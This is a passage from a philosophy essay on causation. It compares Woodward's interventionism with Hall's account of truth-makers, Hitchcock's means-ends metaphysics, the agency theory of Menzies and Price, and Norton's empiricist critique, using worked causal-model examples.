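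The same steps determine which equations belong in a causal model. Hall uses a diagram of simple neurons, but Fischer's trainee assassin, whose supervisor will shoot if she doesn't, has the same structure. Let C be 1 if the trainee shoots, D be 1 if her bullet is in the air a moment later, and E be 1 if the victim dies. Someone who forgot about the supervisor might write D = C and E = D. Together these imply that the victim would have lived if the trainee had not shot, which is false. Hall lets E depend on every earlier variable in the model and applies his steps to each combination of values:

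| Trainee shoots (C) | Her bullet is in the air (D) | Victim dies (E) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Her bullet hits |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Her bullet is gone, and the supervisor has not fired |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Both bullets are in the air |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | The supervisor's bullet hits |

The correct equation is therefore E = 1 − C + CD. It gives the right answer even though the supervisor does not appear in the model.

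Hall also claims a practical benefit from asking what would make each equation true, which is how he found an ambiguity in the usual equations for Suzy, Billy and the bottle. These include a variable BH, which is 1 if Billy's stone hits. The equation BH = BT × (1 − SH) seems right because once Suzy's stone has hit, there is no bottle left for Billy's to hit. The equation BS = max(SH, BH) implies that the bottle survives if neither stone hits, which seems right because we imagine that Billy's stone never arrived. So "BH = 0" refers to a missing bottle in the first equation and a missing stone in the second. Hall argues that if we settle on one meaning, we have to revise one of the equations. The model that seemed to deliver the ordinary verdict on Suzy therefore depends on the ambiguity.

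This benefit is real, but we can get it without the fundamental laws. If we asked an experimenter to set BH to 0 while Billy's stone was in flight, she would have to ask whether to catch the stone or take away the bottle. For this kind of reason, Woodward already recommends describing the experiment behind a causal claim.

Hall's steps also have limits as an account of truth-makers. They apply to a particular place and time, so they don't directly cover general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". He sets aside the complications of relativity and laws that involve chance. The laws do not determine what Suzy would have been doing if she had not thrown, and Hall relies on our sense that she would have stood idle. Still, he has offered a candidate answer in non-causal terms, so Woodward cannot dismiss the metaphysician's question on the ground that nobody has any idea how to answer it.

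### Two senses of "ontology"

Woodward replies that philosophers use "ontology" for two different things. One is the choice of objects, properties and variables used to describe some part of the world. For example, whether we treat total cholesterol as one variable or two affects which drugs doctors prescribe. The other is the search for truth-makers, the things that make claims true. A causal claim might be made true by a relation between universals (properties that many things can share), by powers that objects possess, or only by a pattern in what happens. Woodward accepts that his approach needs a good choice of variables but denies that it needs an account of truth-makers. Two cardiologists can run the same trials and treat their patients in the same way even if they disagree about powers.

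This distinction answers the complaint that interventionism has no ontology at all. It also lets Woodward adopt part of Hall's work, since deciding whether "BH = 0" is about the stone or the bottle is a matter of choosing variables. But distinguishing two subjects does not show that only one is worth studying.

Woodward imagines an oracle who reveals the truth-makers of causal claims, to show how little researchers would gain from knowing them. Suppose a statistician has data on anxiety, weight and blood pressure, and wants to know which affects which. The oracle tells her that causal claims are true because of relations between universals. This doesn't help her, because that would be true whether anxiety raised blood pressure or blood pressure raised anxiety. She still has to look for independent variables or run an experiment.

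How well the argument works depends on what the oracle tells her. If the oracle says that causes transfer energy or momentum to their effects, she will know to look for a physical connection. If it says that Papineau's theory is correct, she will learn that the causal order is the one with independent noise terms, which is nearly a method of inference. The argument therefore counts only against theories of truth-makers that fit every possible causal order equally well. It also judges these theories by how much they help with inference, but Hall and Paul want such a theory for a different purpose.

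Woodward adds that sciences succeed without knowledge of the fundamental physics. In the 1850s the English physician John Snow correctly argued from the pattern of deaths in London that contaminated water spread cholera, though he knew neither the bacterium responsible nor the underlying physics. If causal knowledge required knowing the kind of truth-makers Hall proposes, nobody would have any, since physicists still lack a complete fundamental theory.

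Hall can accept all of this, because his claim is about what makes causal claims true, not what people must know to establish them. People knew that water relieves thirst long before chemists discovered that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and the chemists were still right to investigate. Woodward could reply that their discovery led to new predictions and new substances, and ask what metaphysicians have achieved that compares. That is a reasonable challenge, but it concerns what metaphysics has accomplished so far, not whether it has anything to discover.

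### Useless questions and empty ones

Lewis held a view called Humean supervenience, that particular facts spread out through space and time settle everything else, including what causes what. According to a review of the collection *Metaphysics and Science*, Woodward calls the question of whether such facts settle causal structure "unilluminating and irrelevant" to understanding our conception of causation and its relation to evidence.

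Taken literally, this means only that the question does not help with those two subjects. It could still have an answer. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died makes no difference to anyone's methods, but there was such a number. To conclude that Lewis's question is empty, Woodward would need a further premise, such as that a question has no content if its answer makes no difference to anything we could observe. The logical positivists defended such a principle in the 1920s and 1930s, but never found a version that excluded metaphysics without also excluding parts of science.

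Woodward's approach doesn't depend on that premise. He can hold that anyone who wants to understand how people reason about causes, and how they should, may leave the question of what makes causal claims true to others. Strandin's reading of interventionism as a theory of how we learn about causes already leaves that question aside. Woodward would then object only to the claim that his project cannot succeed without Hall and Paul's, not to their project itself.

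### Means-ends metaphysics

Some metaphysical questions may be worth keeping in a changed form. In *Events and Times*, Hitchcock (2012) proposes a "means-ends metaphysics", in which one states a goal and then proves that a certain way of describing the world suits it. He places this in a tradition that goes back to Kant. Carnap also belongs to this tradition, since he argued in 1950 that philosophers who ask whether numbers exist are really asking whether to adopt a language that refers to them. Woodward similarly asks how stable a case of double prevention is instead of whether it is really causation.

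Hitchcock's example is the question of whether an event's time is essential to it, or whether the same event could have happened at another time. The answer matters in Bennett's story, in which April rain keeps a forest from burning in May and the forest burns in June instead. If the time is essential, the June fire would not have existed without the rain, and on a simple counterfactual theory the rain caused it. If the same fire could have happened in May, the rain only delayed it. Thinking harder about what fires are does not seem to settle which view is right.

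Hitchcock turns this into a methodological question about which kind of variable best represents the effects of possible interventions on a system. He argues that this question has a demonstrably correct answer. We can see what a demonstration would look like by comparing two models of the forest.

The first has a single variable for the fire, with the values "none", "May" and "June", as if there were one fire that could occur at either time. The second has a separate variable for each month. M is 1 if the forest burns in May, and J is 1 if it burns in June. Let R be 1 if it rains heavily in April, and suppose that lightning strikes in both months and that a forest can burn only once. Then:

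M = 1 − R

J = 1 − M

With the rain, M is 0 and J is 1, and without it, M is 1 and J is 0. The first model can represent both outcomes equally well. But suppose the rain doesn't come, and firefighters put out the May fire as soon as it starts. This intervention sets M to 0, so J becomes 1. The forest will burn in June, and the firefighters should be ready to return.

The first model cannot represent what they did. Setting its variable to "June" would mean they arranged a June fire, and setting it to "none" would mean they prevented one, but they stopped the May fire without controlling whether lightning would start one in June. The second model can represent this intervention and every outcome that the first model can, so it is better for predicting the effects of acting at different times. An insurer who pays the same amount whenever the forest burns has a different goal and could use a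 single variable just as well.

A metaphysician may reply that this shows how planners should represent fires, but not whether the June fire could have happened in May. We can then ask what else depends on the answer. Whether the rain caused the fire seemed to depend on it, but the equations let us describe the rain's effects without deciding. The rain prevented a fire in May, allowed one in June, and made no difference to whether the forest burned.

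The method needs an agreed goal. When two goals favour different concepts, as control and responsibility do in the case of Suzy and Billy, the method gives an answer for each goal but does not choose between the goals.

### The agency theory

If causal concepts serve human goals, causation itself may seem to depend on us. In 1993 Menzies and Price defended a theory that comes closer to that view than Woodward's does. They held that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They compared causation to colour. On a familiar view, a tomato is red if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. Philosophers call colour a secondary quality because this definition refers to a human response. Menzies and Price thought the concept of causation similarly refers to our experience as agents.

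An obvious objection to explaining causation in terms of agency is that there would have been no causes before there were agents. Menzies and Price answered that sunsets were red before anyone could see them, because we apply our actual standard of redness to the past, and that we can apply our causal concepts in the same way. Nobody can bring about an earthquake by moving continents, but they argued that a shift in the earth's plates resembles, in its intrinsic features, other events that people can use to bring something about.

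Woodward considers Menzies and Price's theory too subjective. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, quotes his objections at length and answers them. Woodward holds that if changing X is a way to change Y, this connection would exist "even if we did not exist at all". Denying this, he argues, would credit people with a magical power to create connections by taking an interest in them. He also asks why people and animals would bother to distinguish causes from correlates if there were only correlations in the world and we projected the rest. He doubts, too, that similarity can play the role they give it. Small models of natural processes often fail at full scale because processes they leave out become important. To know that a model resembles the earth's crust in the right way, we would need to know that the same causes operate in both.

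Price replies that everybody has to extend causal notions beyond what we can manipulate. We all assume that causes inside the sun work much as they do here, and whatever justifies Woodward in assuming this will also justify Menzies and Price. Price also argues that a concept can reflect our own situation and still have a point. For example, a visitor has to know where "here" is to use a city map, even though "here" isn't a feature on the map.

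Price accepts almost all of Woodward's objection that a free action, such as giving patients a placebo, is not always an intervention. He compares learning this to learning about colours. Someone who judges a tie's colour under a shop's lamps may have to correct the judgment in daylight. Similarly, people begin by treating their own voluntary actions as good tests of what causes what, and learn when they are not.

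Price also proposes dropping the definition of causation. He wants philosophers to explain instead why creatures like us came to think in causal terms, a project he calls philosophical anthropology. Our ancestors had to be agents to acquire causal concepts, but they did not need the concept of agency first, so the worry about circularity no longer arises. This project is close to Woodward's functional approach. Price quotes Woodward's question about what role or function the concept of causation plays in our lives, and thinks his own project is in keeping with it.

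One disagreement remains, over how objective causation is. Price imagines a region of the universe where heat flows and cups break in the opposite direction in time, so its inhabitants remember what we call the future. They would plan for what we call the past and think that causation runs the other way. He compares this to the word "foreigner". Foreigners are real, and we can discover facts about them, but people on each side of a border apply the word to those on the other, and neither side is mistaken. Price concludes that causation, too, is less objective than it seems from our own point of view.

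In another of Price's examples, we can reach a distant region only through two tunnels in space and time. Clocks sent through different tunnels would come out running in opposite directions, so what we could bring about in the region would depend on which tunnel we used. Price thinks Woodward must either extend causal notions outwards from our viewpoint, as Price does, or insist that the region has a true direction of causation that nobody could discover.

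These examples are less of a problem for Woodward than they seem. In our part of the universe, independence among variables helps reveal which way causation runs. In a region where heat flowed the other way, those patterns would presumably be reversed too. The inhabitants would then disagree with us because their surroundings were different, and not merely because they themselves were different. Similarly, people in Norway and New Zealand point in opposite directions when they point up, but both are right about which way a dropped cup will fall. Price could reply that only beings who act would care about this pattern enough to call one end of it the cause. Woodward can agree, because that is a claim about why we have the concept of causation.

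Price also mentions a more ordinary source of variation. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't blame a stranger in a distant city, though the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought some. Woodward concedes that our causal judgments depend on what we regard as a serious possibility, which makes them slightly subjective. But people who disagree about whether the stranger was a cause can still agree about what would have happened if he had brought antibiotics.

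### Minimal realism

Woodward's position is a minimal realism. He holds that there are facts about what would happen under interventions, and therefore about which correlations are causal, that do not depend on what anyone believes, wants or is able to do. He adds no theory of what these facts consist in. Our goals explain why we have concepts for these relationships and not for others. As Hall describes the view, these relationships matter so much to us because we are interested in manipulating our surroundings.

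The functional approach needs at least a realism on which causal connections do not depend on our interests. A fisherman who wedges his barometer's needle in place will not prevent the storm, however much he wants to and whatever his community means by "cause". We can explain his failure by saying that the needle and the storm have the wrong kind of connection for preventing storms, but we could not do so if that connection depended on our interests. This explanation is equally good whether causation consists in powers, universals or patterns, so it requires no further realism.

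A metaphysician may find minimal realism unstable, since someone who admits that there are causal facts seems to owe an account of what they are. But we often know that something is a fact without knowing what it consists in. Everyone knows that some events happened before others, though philosophers still dispute what makes this so. Someone who wants to explain why causal reasoning works can reasonably stop at minimal realism, though someone who wants to know what exists would need to go further.

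### Norton's empiricism

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks there is nothing further to find. In *The Metaphysics of Causation: An Empiricist Critique* (2022), he argues that making a science fit ideas of cause and effect either restricts what it can say about the facts or does not, and that every general restriction philosophers have proposed has failed. Newton called it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but his own theory of gravity became the leading example of such action. In the nineteenth century, philosophers identified causation with determinism, but quantum physicists later found events that earlier states do not determine. Many philosophers now say that causes change the probabilities of their effects. Norton replies that some physical theories allow several futures without assigning probabilities to them.

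Norton concludes that calling something a cause adds no fact to what the sciences have found. In Ohm's law, the voltage across a conductor equals the current times the resistance. Saying that the voltage pushes the current through makes the law easier to understand, because we know what pushing is like, but it adds nothing to the law's content. Norton compares causal labels to florists' division of plants into flowers and weeds, which is useful to them but has no deeper basis in botany.

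Norton accepts that the moon's gravity raises the tides, so he isn't a sceptic like Hume. He thinks some labels are more useful than others, and he recommends a version of interventionism on which a causal process is one that carries the effects of a manipulation through a network of dependencies. The theory takes some manipulations, such as a person throwing a switch, as a starting point and leaves it to neuroscientists to explain how someone's decision moves her hand. This avoids the circle in Woodward's definition, but it also makes the theory centre on human beings, for which Norton sees no need to apologise.

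Norton agrees with Woodward about "downward" causation, in which a large-scale property affects small-scale parts. Warm water, for example, evaporates faster than cold. In Norton's rough model, the chance that a molecule moves fast enough to escape is roughly proportional to e^(−mV²/2kT), where m is its mass, V is the escape speed, k is a constant and T is the temperature. Raising the temperature therefore raises the chance that each molecule escapes, and for an interventionist this makes the temperature a cause. A cook who wants to thicken a sauce needs to know about the temperature, and a list of molecular collisions would not help. Some philosophers reject downward causation on the principle that the small-scale causes leave nothing for the large-scale one to do, but Norton thinks that no further fact could show that the temperature is not a cause.

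Woodward and Norton disagree about causes that nobody can manipulate. Electric currents in the earth's molten core produce its magnetic field, and Woodward would call them a cause because we can make sense of a possible intervention on them. Norton sees no reason to extend the interventionist label to them. The label is useful because it marks processes we can exploit, and he thinks it would lose that advantage if we extended it. His position is consistent, but it fits poorly with his own view that causal labels are useful because they help us understand remote processes by comparing them with familiar ones. A geophysicist who thinks of the core as similar to a wire coil in a laboratory gets this benefit, so she has a practical reason to call the currents a cause.

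Norton's version also relies on a distinction between dependencies, which can carry the effects of a manipulation, and mere correlations. Norton leaves it to the individual sciences to find out which connections are dependencies. Papineau's 2025 theory would give a general answer if his reduction of causation succeeded. Kistler doubts that any theory reduces causation completely but allows that some of the main ones can complement one another. The 2026 summary by Weinberger and colleagues offers no reduction, but it explains how people can tell dependencies from correlations.
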